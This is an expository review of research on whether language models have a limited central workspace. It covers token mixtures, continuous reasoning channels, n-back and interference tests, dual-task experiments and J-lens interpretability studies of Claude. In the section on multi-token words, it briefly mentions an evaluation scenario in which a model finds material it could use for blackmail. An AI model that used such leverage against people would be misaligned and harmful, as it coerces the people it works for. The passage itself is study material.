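Wu and colleagues mixed two words with different meanings in proportions of 60 and 40 per cent and decoded the stream after each layer. Traces of both continuations grew in the first two or three layers, then the stronger one took over and the weaker one faded. The model's prediction was nearly the same as if it had received only the stronger word. Adding random noise to the proportions, so that the same word didn't always dominate, raised the scores above those of ordinary sampling. The mixtures had therefore lost, among other things, the variety that comes from random sampling.

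Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, found a further reason why mixtures make so little difference. In QwQ, the average mixture gave hardly any weight to a second candidate. It was about as uneven as 96 per cent of one word and 4 per cent of another.

In *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, Backour (2026) mixed words in set proportions, such as half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky", and asked for the colour. A model that preserved the mixture would have given "red" a probability of 50 per cent, but the average was 99.5 per cent. An uneven mixture can't explain that gap. Most of the effect comes from training. On a scale where 1 means that the final layer preserves the proportions and 0 means that it switches abruptly at the halfway point, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored 0.33, while copies of it with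 random weights scored 0.73. The 27-billion-parameter version scored 0.13.

Like binocular rivalry, this is better evidence for competition between incompatible readings than for a small capacity, because the same model can easily represent two different words at two positions.

Backour also showed that repeated feedback would destroy a mixture even if the layers preserved it perfectly. Let *w* be the share of word A in a mixture of A and B. Suppose that each word, on its own, makes its own continuation *e* to the power of *L* times as likely as the other's. Then

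next share of A = 1 / (1 + exp(−*L*(2*w* − 1)))

With *L* = 4, a mixture of 60 and 40 per cent becomes 69 and 31 after one step, then 82 and 18, then 93 and 7. With *L* = 1, it becomes 55 and 45, then 52 and 48, then 51 and 49, and a mixture that starts at 40 and 60 approaches the same even split. The larger share grows when *L* is above 2, or odds of about 7 to 1, while below that all mixtures become alike and the information in them is lost. In text generated by two pretrained models, *L* was mostly above 2.

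A small lead that grows round by round is closer to the self-amplifying activity of the neuronal workspace than a single draw is. But ordinary language models don't run this loop, since they receive one whole token at each step. And both candidates lose their separate identities when *L* is low, which the theory doesn't describe.

### What a wider channel adds

Coconut feeds back a full vector instead of a mixture of words, so it might avoid the collapse. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues repeated the experiment with the invented categories and then removed the vectors. GPT-2 still got the same 99.0 per cent right, and none of the four models dropped by more than one percentage point. The final answer already dominated at the first step. The models had learned to work out the answer while reading the question and then carry it forward, so their success doesn't show whether they can hold several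 candidates at once.

In small models that learned the task from scratch, by contrast, the vectors favoured the correct next category but also gave considerable weight to its rivals. Removing the vectors reduced the accuracy of a two-layer model from 94.5 to 13.8 per cent. As in He and Wu's experiments, the drop may exaggerate how much the model needs the vectors, but together with the weight given to rivals it is good evidence that the model used them. Width mattered more than depth. Among models with about 15 million parameters, one with two layers and 768 dimensions reached 96.0 per cent, while one with 12 layers and 320 dimensions reached 72.4. This fits the idea that the residual stream needs enough dimensions to hold several candidates.

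A model can therefore carry several candidates through a wide channel if it learns to do so from the beginning, at least on a small puzzle. Tirosh and colleagues trained language models with up to a billion parameters in this way. Their design, LIFT, keeps the sampled token and adds a mixture of the 1,024 most likely tokens. During training, a second language model supplies the mixtures so that the model being trained can still process all positions in parallel. After training, the model uses its own mixtures.

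When trained on the same amount of text, LIFT had 5 to 5.5 per cent lower perplexity than an ordinary transformer. With the same amount of computation, the ordinary transformer could train on over 40 per cent more text, and LIFT's advantage shrank to between 1 and 2 per cent. The single-token limit seems to do little harm in ordinary text prediction, where the cache already supplies most of what the model needs.

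The advantage was much larger when a model had to follow a sequence of shuffles of five objects. An ordinary two-layer transformer solved sequences of up to six shuffles but did no better than chance on sequences of 12, even after eight times as much training. LIFT solved all sequences of 12, although its training mixtures came from the same transformer that had failed on them. With mixtures from a recurrent network, LIFT was 96 per cent accurate on sequences of 32 shuffles, twice the longest it had trained on.

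An ordinary token would have been wide enough for this task. Only one arrangement of the five objects is correct after each shuffle, naming one of the 120 possible arrangements takes less than 7 bits, and each arrangement was a single token in the vocabulary. The transformer failed because it had to answer in one pass and couldn't write down the arrangement after each shuffle. LIFT's advantage here was that it could send a result back to the lower layers at every step, not that it had room for several candidates.

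Widening the channel also has drawbacks. People can no longer read the intermediate steps, and Coconut trains slowly because it has to compute its vectors one after another. A discrete token may also protect against drift. "Stove" enters the model as the same vector every time, whereas small errors in a mixture can grow from step to step, as Backour's equation shows.

### Competing words and competing thoughts

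The token meets the four conditions only if the contents are words, and a thought rarely corresponds to one word. "Stove" and "cooker" compete for the same place although they express the same idea. If a model is about to recommend either tea or coffee, both answers may begin with "I", so sampling "I" does not choose between them. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues observed that even the more evenly mixed tokens usually combined prepositions or punctuation marks. A mixture of "(" and "{", for example, reflects uncertainty about notation rather than two lines of thought.

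Contents can also be active at positions where they have no chance of being the next word. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had two candidate rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit", active long before either could be the next word, and sampling the line's first word, "His", did not choose between them.

The words also compete on how likely they are to come next, regardless of how much they matter to the rest of the system. After "put the kettle on", "the" is more likely than almost any other word, however little information it gives the other layers.

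Sampling a token does sometimes settle a question. In a written calculation, choosing "21" over "22" decides the result, and every layer then works with that number. Hao and colleagues note that most words in written reasoning serve fluency, while a few require difficult planning. At those few words, competition among tokens comes close to competition among thoughts, because the text happens to put a whole result into one word. If the same result were spread over a sentence, it would never compete as a unit.

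The sampled token also doesn't hold content the way a workspace does, because sampling the next token doesn't displace it. The text keeps both, and after 1,000 draws the model can read 1,000 tokens. If anything here is a workspace, it is the growing text, which contents enter through sampling. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could accept a workspace of that size, but only if contents competed to enter it, and at most positions the only competitors are ways of continuing the sentence.

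The sampled token is better described as an output that the model reads back, like the steps a person writes down when doing a long sum. Writing out the steps helps people with calculations they can't keep in mind, and it makes a model less dependent on its internal reportable representations. Unlike a transformer, though, a person can also return to a thought without writing it down.

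## Behavioural tests of how much a language model can hold at once

Psychologists first inferred the human capacity limit from delays and errors, without looking inside the brain, and researchers can study language models the same way. A model might behave as if all its tasks had to pass through one limited stage, even if none of its attention heads, routers or layers looks like one.

The same error can have different causes. Suppose a model reads a long list of appointments, some of which change several times, and then gives the wrong time for the dentist appointment. If the cause is a shared central limit, any demanding second task should make such errors more common, even one unrelated to appointments. If the cause is interference between similar items, adding more appointments should increase errors, but unrelated tasks shouldn't. If the model misunderstood the task or never learned it,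 clearer instructions or some training should remove the problem.

Only a central limit predicts the human pattern, in which two unrelated tasks delay or exclude each other, as in the psychological refractory period and the attentional blink. A model can't respond late as a person does, because it does roughly the same amount of computation for every token. The nearest equivalents are more errors and longer written reasoning. For these to count as the human pattern, the model should manage each task alone, do worse when it does both, and improve again when the second task's text is still there but the model can ignore it. The last comparison matters because extra text can cause errors even if it sets no task.

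### Matching letters in a sequence

In the n-back task, a person sees a series of letters and reports whether each one matches the letter *n* places earlier. With *n* = 2, the last letter of "r, t, k, t" is a match. The last letter of "r, k, t, r" matches the letter three places back instead, a near miss that psychologists call a lure.

Dongyu Gong, Xingchen Wan and Dingmin Wang gave chat models the *n*-back task in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (2023) and proposed that language models have a limited working memory too. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse as *n* increased, although each sequence had only 24 letters and the models could still read all of them. Some of the decline in such tests may come from models misunderstanding the task. In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024), Xiaoyang Hu and Richard Lewis sorted models into three levels of performance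 and found that the levels also differed in how well the models understood the task and kept to it. A weak model might start with 3-back and then switch to an easier version.

Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, avoided this problem by training small transformers only on the task. Their main model had one layer, one attention head and no MLP, and they trained 50 copies for each *n*. As *n* rose, accuracy fell and attention weights became more spread out. The copies did better at positions where more weight went to the correct earlier letter. Gong and Zhang suggested that the spread of attention causes the limit. However, most of their slightly larger models, with two layers or several heads, were over 95 per cent accurate for every *n* they tried.

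In *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) confirmed that a two-layer transformer can learn such tasks perfectly, so the architecture doesn't impose the limit. Much larger pretrained models still make errors. The researchers proposed that these models mix several letters in one representation and have to suppress the irrelevant ones to answer correctly.

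Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, tested this explanation against the earlier one in 15 pretrained models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Gong measured sensitivity, which is 0 at chance and rises as a model better distinguishes matches from non-matches. Median sensitivity fell from 2.57 for *n* = 1 to 0.91 for *n* = 4 and 0.52 for *n* = 6. With *n* = 2, the models typically accepted 79 per cent of the lures next to the correct position, but only 4 per cent of other non-matching letters. Drifting into an easier task could explain little of this, because the answers fitted the wrong *n* best in only 14 of 90 cases.

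Spread-out attention was not the main cause either. When models missed a true match with *n* = 2, the most important heads were attending to the wrong place in only 16 per cent of cases. A simple classifier could tell matches from lures almost perfectly from the residual stream, so the model had computed the necessary information but failed to use it. Sharpening the top heads' attention raised sensitivity by only 0.05. Removing half the information about which letters stood at the other positions raised it by 0.60, while removing random information of the same size had no effect. With half the information about the other letters removed, the largest model did better at 3-back than it had at 2-back without the intervention.

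This is strong evidence that similar items interfere with each other. Here letters interfere with other letters, whereas in Marti and colleagues' experiment a different task made people miss the target. That difference weakens the parallel a workspace theorist might draw from the fact that the missed targets also left usable traces in the brain. The models Gong tested are also far behind today's best, and training can clearly remove the problem, at least in a small transformer that does only this task.

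### Old values of the same variable

In proactive interference, older information disrupts the recall of newer information. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, studied this with lists in which 46 variables, such as "visual art" and "landform", kept getting new values in random order. At the end, the model had to give the latest value of each. As the number of values per variable rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell by roughly the same number of points with every doubling, and many models approached zero. The wrong answers were mostly older values of the same variable, though at the highest loads many models also gave values that had never appeared in the list. People's accuracy, by contrast, falls somewhat at first and then levels off.

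Misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation, because models that could correctly state where the answer was did no better. Telling them to forget the earlier values of a variable improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates, and the errors then clustered just before the instruction. Wang and Sun had more success inserting a fake exchange in which a user asked for the current values and the assistant answered, so that the earlier list looked like a finished task. With 150 updates per variable, Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well as it had with 30 to 45 without the exchange.

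Wang and Sun conclude that models have a single limited capacity to resist interference. Their best evidence comes from an experiment that kept the list the same length and changed only the number of variables to report. Llama 4 Maverick got nearly everything right when it had to report two variables, but less than 5 per cent when it had to report all 46. Confusion between old and new values of one variable can't explain this drop by itself, because the list contained just as many old values in both cases. But a model that reports 46 variables also writes a much longer answer, and each value it writes may interfere with the next. An experimenter could separate these effects by telling a model to track all 46 variables and then asking for only one.

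Later results don't fit a single capacity well. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *Transformers Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models similar lists and asked for either the first or the latest value of each variable. If one capacity determined both scores, models that did well on one task should have done well on the other, but scores on one task explained only 4 per cent of the variation in scores on the other. A shared limit could still play some part, since models may also differ in how strongly they favour early text.

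When models failed to give the latest value, 56 per cent of the errors were other values of the same variable, and only 0.7 per cent came from a different variable, although the list contained 45 others with just as many updates. In a common stage, any content could displace any other, so we would expect more errors from different variables. Part of the difference arises because a model can rule out words of the wrong category, such as "moraine" when the variable is a kind of visual art.

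Not every model still fails this severely. On a scale where perfect recall would score about 200, OpenAI's o1 scored 186 for first values but 22 for latest values, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 and 170. A transformer can therefore largely resist proactive interference, at least for lists of this kind.

### Crowded pictures

Models that process images as well as text have a related difficulty. To distinguish a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle, a model has to represent which colour belongs to which shape. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Declan Campbell and colleagues, 2024) uses it to explain why such models fail at apparently simple tasks with several objects. If a system represents all the objects at once with the same resources, it can mix up their features. Processing the objects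 one at a time would avoid this.

A drop in accuracy as a picture gets more crowded could reflect either a capacity limit or interference between objects, because adding objects also adds pairs that a model could mix up. Two objects form one pair, and eight form 28. An experimenter can separate the two explanations by keeping the number of objects fixed and changing how many features they share. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) reports that accuracy drops noticeably in scenes with several objects, especially when the objects are close together or share features. The effect of shared features supports the interference explanation.

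Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that vision-language models use an index of each object's position in the image to keep its features together, and traced binding errors to failures of this index. If the index fails, a model may confuse two objects regardless of its capacity. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* treats these failures as a current problem, but the studies it cites for them date from 2023 to 2025, so it is uncertain how badly the newest models are affected.

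### Written and unwritten information

Recent models show little sign of a human-like limit in ordinary memory tests. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 people with nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on ten classic tasks. These included repeating digits, recalling stories and finding routes on a memorised map. The models were close to perfect on all ten. Every model repeated digit sequences of all lengths up to 20, whereas people averaged 6.88. Asking the models to imitate a person with limited memory made little difference on most tasks. Their scores became much more human-like when the researchers let them answer only from four short notes, which in effect added a small external workspace.

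The ten tasks included n-back with *n* up to 3, on which the models in Gong's experiments did badly. Gong used older models, took their immediate preference as the answer and put four lures into every sequence, so the results aren't directly comparable.

Near-perfect recall of a text may be weak evidence of working memory, because the text stays available through the key-value cache. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, therefore tested memory for information that never appears in the text. They asked 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10 without saying it, then asked in separate trials whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. If a model has settled on a number, its probabilities of answering "yes" should add up to 1. For 11 models, the sum was below 0.05, meaning they almost always answered "no". A sum near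 1 would not prove that a model had a number in mind, because a model that answered "yes" at random in a tenth of the trials would get the same result.

In another game, GPT-4o had to think of an object and answer questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. It answered 250 questions without contradicting itself in 13.5 per cent of games. Huang and colleagues attribute the contradictions to the lack of a lasting internal state. But when they told the model the object at every step, it still succeeded in only 21 per cent of games, so most of the contradictions must have another cause. The number game is better evidence that this state is missing, and its results look more like a failure to choose a number at all than a lack of capacity to hold one. All 17 models tested are now old.

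### Two tasks at once

None of these tests combines two unrelated tasks, which is what the human pattern requires. Some evidence suggests models can do this without difficulty. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, found that when a prompt contains examples of several tasks, a model can work on them simultaneously and assign some probability to the answer each task requires. Larger models matched the mixture of tasks in the prompt more closely. This is evidence against a strict limit of one task at a time. But the software samples only one answer, so the experiment doesn't require the model to complete more than one task.

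Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, made models do arithmetic while reading. They mixed the words of a sentence with the parts of a calculation, as in "The 2 cocktail + blended 3 =", and then asked about the sentence. In a control condition, the model saw the calculation but could ignore it. Some sentences were implausible, such as "The cocktail blended the bartender", which people under cognitive load tend to misread as the more sensible version.

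In four of the seven models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, doing the sums generally reduced comprehension no more than the distracting text alone did. GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini understood implausible sentences less well when they had to calculate, but o3-mini and o4-mini still got nearly everything right. The 14 people with usable data in Emura and Sugawara's study got 84 per cent of the implausible sentences right when they ignored the calculation and 75 per cent when they solved it. Their score on plausible sentences also fell by 6 points. The human sample was too small for statistical tests.

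A larger drop in performance doesn't always mean more competition. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) reports that o4-mini solved 93 per cent of school maths problems, but only 27 per cent when it was given three in a row and also had to follow a formatting rule. If all three answers had to be right, a model that solved each problem 93 per cent of the time would succeed about 80 per cent of the time even without the rule, so giving it three problems may explain some of the drop but probably not most of it. The formatting rule also applies to the answer itself, so the two tasks are related.

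*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) kept the main problem the same and added a separate task. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

| Main task | No second task | Remember three words | Count a keyword | Do arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 88.3 | 88.5 | 82.2 | 85.1 |
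| Following a chain of facts | 97.2 | 95.9 | 94.8 | 94.3 |
| Analogies | 45.0 | 38.5 | 40.8 | 38.6 |

Most of these losses are small, and they depend on which tasks are combined. Remembering words hurt performance on analogies but not on maths. By comparison, shuffling the sentences of several maths problems together lowered accuracy from 89.5 to 55.1 per cent without adding any task. Prompts with a second task tended to be longer, so the extra text may account for part of the loss on those prompts.

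The most careful test so far is Dai and Fan's (2026) *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, which showed 205 models rows of identical items and measured how long a row each model could usually count exactly. The median was 50 and the maximum 627, and accuracy dropped sharply beyond a model's limit. This drop doesn't establish a fixed capacity, because the limit also depends on how the items are separated. One model could count to 89 when the separators were commas but only to 19 when they were section signs.

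Dai and Fan then gave two recent models another task before the row of items. In one control condition, the prompt already contained the answer to that task. In another, the model only had to answer a reading question. The table gives the average counting limit over five runs.

| Other task | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 357 |
| Grid with the answer printed | 88 | 324 |
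| Reading question | 85 | 367 |
| Following a chain of pointers | 63 | 332 |
| Applying a rule to a row | 87 | 387 |
| Applying a rule to a grid | 84 | 291 |

With the chain of pointers, Claude Sonnet 5 still followed the chain correctly but lost a third of its counting range in every run. This is the closest a model's outputs have come to the human pattern, because the two tasks are different, the model can do each alone, and comparable text without the task harms counting much less. The grid's effect on Gemini is less certain, since it was not statistically distinguishable from the effect of the printed answer.

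However, a central limit should make many pairs of demanding tasks interfere, and the rule for rows had no clear effect in either model. An earlier single run had suggested losses of 36 and 28 per cent for that task, but these disappeared when Dai and Fan repeated it. The grid and the count may still have interfered in Claude Sonnet 5, with the loss falling on the grid instead of the count. The model solved the grid only 65 per cent of the time, although Dai and Fan had chosen a size well within its measured ability.

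The pointer result also has an explanation that doesn't involve shared capacity. Counting broke down at 62 to 64 items in all five runs with the pointers, but it also broke down at 63 in one of the five runs with the harmless reading question. The chain of pointers may therefore reliably trigger a weakness that already exists at about that length.

Changing the distance between the tasks would be a good further test. In people, the attentional blink disappears when the second target comes late enough. If a model's losses also shrank as the two tasks moved apart in the text, across many unrelated pairs of tasks, a shared central limit would be much more plausible.

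## The small set of reportable representations inside language models, and its capacity

Behavioural tests can't settle whether a small shared stage causes a model's errors. Gurnee and colleagues instead looked inside Claude for representations of things it could say if the occasion arose. They chose this criterion because experimenters usually treat information as consciously accessible if a person can report it. They then measured how many of these representations are active at once and tested what else the model uses them for. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

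### Words a model is disposed to say

The search used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table showing how sensitive each output of a calculation is to a small change in each input. Here the inputs are the numbers in the residual stream at one layer and position, and the outputs are the numbers in the final residual stream at the same position or a later one. The unembedding then converts changes in the final stream into changes in the scores of words. If a change of 0.1 along some direction at "kettle" raises the score of "stove" by 0.3 a few words later, the sensitivity is 3.

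The same direction can have different effects in different contexts, so a single text could mislead. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobians over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

*J* = average of ∂(final stream at position *t*′) / ∂(stream at a given layer and position *t*)

The average is over all texts, all positions *t*, and all positions *t*′ from *t* onwards. Each layer has its own *J*. Suppose that the sensitivity of "stove" to one direction is 2, 3 and 4 in three contexts, and its sensitivity to another direction is 6, −6 and 0. The averages are 3 and 0. The second direction can have a larger effect in a particular context, but only the first generally makes the model more likely to output "stove".

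To read a stream *h*, the researchers replace all the remaining layers with this one matrix:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* × norm(*Jh*))

*W* is the unembedding, and norm is the normalisation the model applies before it. The result ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly *h* disposes the model to say it, now or later. Without *J*, this would be the logit lens that Ortu and colleagues used on GPT-2. Each token also has its own J-lens direction, and apart from the normalisation, its score is the dot product of the stream with that direction.

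When the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the model's middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6.

The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so the J-lens directions together may span the whole stream. If every combination of them counted as reportable, every activation could count. The J-space therefore includes only activations that equal a sum of a few J-lens directions with positive weights. Gurnee and colleagues usually allowed up to 25. In a plane with three J-lens directions and a limit of one, the J-space would be three rays from the origin, even though the directions span the whole plane. For a real activation, an algorithm finds a nearby point in the J-space, called the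 J-space component, and treats the remainder as lying outside the J-space.

### The middle layers

J-lens readings are mostly noise in about the first 38% of the model's layers. From there to about 92% of the model's depth, they are sharply peaked on a few words, and the same word often stays at the top for several neighbouring positions. In the last few layers, the readings change from token to token again and mostly give the next word. Gurnee and colleagues treat the middle band as the workspace and the last layers as preparation for output, though they say they drew the upper boundary after looking at the data.

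The noise in the early layers could mean that they contain nothing reportable, or that the lens can't read them. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for the second explanation. It shows that the J-lens is the best linear prediction of the model's average future output if activations follow a bell curve, and estimates how far a real model, Qwen3-8B, departs from this ideal. One error arises because the later layers are not linear, and another because the activations do not follow a bell curve. Both errors are largest far from the output, where the lens also fails.

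Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they have some evidence that doesn't depend on the lens. When they gave the model ambiguous inputs, its activations began to settle on one interpretation at about layer 38.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects that open models lack this sharp layer structure. Gurnee and colleagues also note that the transitions are more gradual in some models, and that sampling only 25 layers makes them look sharper than they are. Where the band begins and ends matters for capacity because some of the counts below include everything that appears anywhere in it.

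### About 25 directions

Gurnee and colleagues counted the active J-lens directions at one position and layer by rebuilding the residual stream from as few of them as possible. Even a random direction would improve the match a little, so they stopped counting when another J-lens direction helped less than a random one would. By this measure, almost no directions are active in the first third of the model, and the median in the middle band is about 25.

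This counts the directions in use, which may be fewer than the number that would fit. Evidence for a limit would require a case in which the model has more to represent but the count stops rising.

The J-space component is also small. It accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance of the activations, beyond what random directions would explain. This is larger than it sounds, because variance depends on squared length, and a component with 10 per cent of a vector's squared length has about 32 per cent of its length.

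The small share of variance, which Gurnee and colleagues cite as a sign of limited capacity, doesn't measure how many contents fit. Two contents with long vectors could account for most of the variance, while 100 contents with short vectors could account for very little. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) also proves that the share can't be used to predict which directions the lens will pick. In its example, one direction has the same effect in every context, and another has effects that cancel out on average. The lens finds only the first. If activity along the second has nine times as much variance, the lens captures 10 per cent of the total. If the amounts are reversed, the same lens captures 90 per cent. The method therefore doesn't guarantee a low share, so the low figure in Claude is a finding about the model.

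The researchers also measured how much lies outside this set. They used a sparse autoencoder to split activations at each layer into features, and checked which features point mainly along a few J-lens directions. At the layer where such features were most common, they made up about 15 per cent of the total, excluding those that merely trigger the next word. Many of the others do bookkeeping, such as marking the first digit of a page range in a citation or the variable of a loop that counts down.

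### Swapping part of a concept

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a small component could still be the part that matters for report. They first extracted a vector for each concept by recording the stream just before Claude answered "Tell me about" that concept, then subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a J-space component, built from 16 J-lens directions, and a remainder. The J-space component typically accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance.

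The researchers then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they replaced the representation of its choice with that of another item in the same category. The swap counted as successful if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers. In a second test, the model had to work out an unstated intermediate step, as in the spider example, and the researchers swapped the representation of that step. This swap counted as successful if the answer that followed from the new step was the model's most likely answer. The table gives the percentage of successful swaps.

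| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88 | 60 |
| J-space component of the concept | 59 | 61 |
| Remainder of the concept | 5 | 28 |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held fixed | 0 | 6 |

Swapping the remainder sometimes worked, but mostly because later layers used it to write the new concept into the J-space. When the researchers prevented this, the effect nearly disappeared (last row).

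In the naming test, the researchers scaled every change to the same size. The results therefore show that the J-space component has more effect than the remainder at equal length, which is the right comparison for asking whether these directions are special. The test didn't measure how much each part contributes at its natural strength, where the remainder is nearly four times as long as the J-space component.

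### Reading a list of 80 words

The best evidence for a capacity limit comes from an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a list of 80 words separated by commas and applied the lens at each comma. They counted a word as present if it was among the top 25 tokens at any layer of the middle band.

When the words were unrelated, the J-space held about six of those already read at any comma. This number stayed flat as the list grew and gave the model more words to represent, and all but the most recent few dropped out. This is much better evidence of a limit than the median of 25 directions.

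Six is the total across the whole band, and only one or two words were present at layer 79. The band covers about 14 of the sampled layers. If the others resemble layer 79, the six words appear 14 to 28 times in total, so each appears in two to five layers on average, and different layers hold partly different words. One or two is probably the fairer estimate of what a single stage holds, because a word that first appears at layer 79 is not available to layer 50.

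By contrast, when all the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 were present within the first few items, including words the model had not read yet. After "shark" alone, the lens showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". A single layer's top 25 can't include 80 words, so this count must combine at least four layers. The model seems to represent the category, which the J-lens shows as many associated words, so these results don't mean that the model can remember 80 animals but only six unrelated words.

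When a list of animals switched to colours, colour words dominated the readout after a single colour. In lists of four 20-word blocks, each category stayed in the readout for its whole block and disappeared within a few words of the next one. An animal word could remain through many later animals but not through a change of subject, unlike in a queue where the newest word always pushes out the oldest.

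The model was only reading these lists, with no instruction to remember anything, so the experiment measured what stays active by default. In a human memory test, by contrast, a person trying to memorise the list would rehearse it. Words can also leave the J-space without being lost to the model, since the models tested by Wang and colleagues repeated sequences of 20 digits without trouble.

### Twenty-five, six or one

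Dehaene and Naccache were at first struck by how high 25 was compared with the usual three or four items in human working memory. They suspected the figure was inflated because several tokens can describe one object or scene, and suggested that the J-space might hold a single "state of mind" instead of dozens of separate contents. The list experiment, which came after their first draft, supports their interpretation. They now describe the capacity as one or two coherent ideas per layer and around six in total.

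Butlin and colleagues worry that the count could be too high or too low. A vocabulary may contain "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" as separate tokens, so one concept can be counted several times. But "sheepdog" may have no token of its own, and neither may the idea of a dog as the one acting rather than the one acted on. If Claude has a real workspace, it may contain many concepts like these that the J-lens can't detect, and its capacity would then be larger than the count.

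There is clear evidence that the J-lens misses words longer than one token. In a scenario where the model discovers material it could use for blackmail, the lens shows only "black", the first piece of the word. Gurnee and colleagues built an alternative, the template lens, for about 12,700 words by averaging activations from passages that were about to continue with each word. On 126 reasoning problems, the J-lens found single-token hidden steps well but did much worse on longer ones, while the template lens did about equally well at every length from one to four tokens. Another method, which rebuilds activations from whole phrases, explained 31 per cent of the variance in Haiku 4.5. That figure can't be compared directly with the 10 per cent above, because the researchers had rescaled the activations, but it also suggests that single tokens give an incomplete picture.

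This problem affects the flat line in the list experiment less, because the experiment tests for particular words that the lens can read. Concepts without a token could raise the total number of contents, but they wouldn't explain why a word that was present at one comma is missing a few commas later. So I am more confident that a limit exists than I am in any particular number for it.

### What the model can do without it

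Gurnee and colleagues also removed much of the J-space and tested the model on 14 tasks. They deleted the ten most active J-lens directions at each position across a range of layers. They kept the direction for any word the intact model was about to output, to disrupt the model's reasoning rather than just block its answer.

Even when they did this over the widest range of layers, the model was about as good as before at answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging sentiment and grammar, and finding an answer stated in a passage. Its accuracy on two-step reasoning fell almost to zero. It also became much worse at analogies, summaries, translation and writing sonnets, where it scored well below the intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Its performance on maths problems fell much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once.

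As in He and Wu's experiments, the damage may exaggerate how much the model depends on the missing part. Swaps disrupt the model less, and they show a similar division. In one experiment, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model processed a Spanish passage. The model output "French" when asked for the language and "Victor Hugo" when asked for a well-known author in that language, but when asked to continue the passage, it still produced fluent Spanish.

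A similar experiment used the length of a line of text, which Claude tracks to break lines in the right place. No numbers appeared in the J-space while it tracked the length. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and a swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not affect where Claude broke its lines.

These results are relevant to scarcity because the model was using the line length, but the J-space did not contain it until a question called for it. There was no good evidence that the width of the residual stream causes ordinary contents to be left out in this way.

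### Reaching many processes

Many processes should be able to use the contents of a workspace. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the model's representation of "France" with that of "China" in prompts about the capital, the language and the continent, and the model gave the right answer for China each time. Of 192 swaps with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 succeeded at normal strength and 101 at double strength. Country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 cases, and number swaps in none at normal strength. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that the J-lens doesn't find.

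In the middle band, the next MLP also responds about ten times as strongly to a J-lens direction as to a random one. Some attention heads are especially good at copying J-lens directions from one position to another. Switching off the top 1 per cent of these heads reduced the model's success rate at reporting a concept planted earlier in the text from 54 to 9 per cent. Switching off the same number of random heads did not lower it.

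Butlin and colleagues find the evidence about attention heads inconclusive because the scores are averages. Each head might copy only some J-lens directions, or copy them imperfectly. The model would then have several partial channels instead of one common channel.

### How much the method builds in

Hoel also objects that the method builds in reportability. The J-lens finds directions that make the model say certain words, so it is no surprise that changing them changes what it says. This is a fair criticism of the naming test, and Gurnee and colleagues agree that some link with speech follows from how they constructed the lens.

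This explanation is less convincing for the other results. The "ant" direction makes the model more likely to say "ant", but swapping it in made the model say "6". The direction might have contained a trace of "6", so the researchers compared swaps of the intermediate step with swaps of the answer. Swapping the step took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network, which suggests that the model used it to compute the answer. The method also does not explain why replacing "Spanish" changed the author but not the language of the continuation.

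The averaging builds in something else, however. Ostrow and colleagues show that the strength with which the lens picks up a direction is the product of three quantities:

strength = size of the effect × steadiness across positions × consistency across contexts

The two scores range from 0 to 1. A direction with an effect of 2 and scores of 0.9 and 0.9 has a strength of 1.62. One with an effect of 5 and scores of 0.9 and 0.2 has a strength of 0.9, so the lens ranks the first direction higher even though its effect is smaller. In small transformers trained on artificial sequences, the lens ranked directions largely as this formula predicts.

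Some workspace-like properties may therefore come partly from the lens. It tends to pick out directions that work the same way in many contexts, which makes the representations it finds look broadly usable, and directions with lasting effects, which makes them look persistent. Contents that change quickly, or that matter in different ways in different contexts, are harder for it to detect, which is another reason to suspect that it undercounts. Ostrow and colleagues propose variants of the lens for faster-changing information, such as syntax. Measuring capacity with these variants could show whether the estimate changes.

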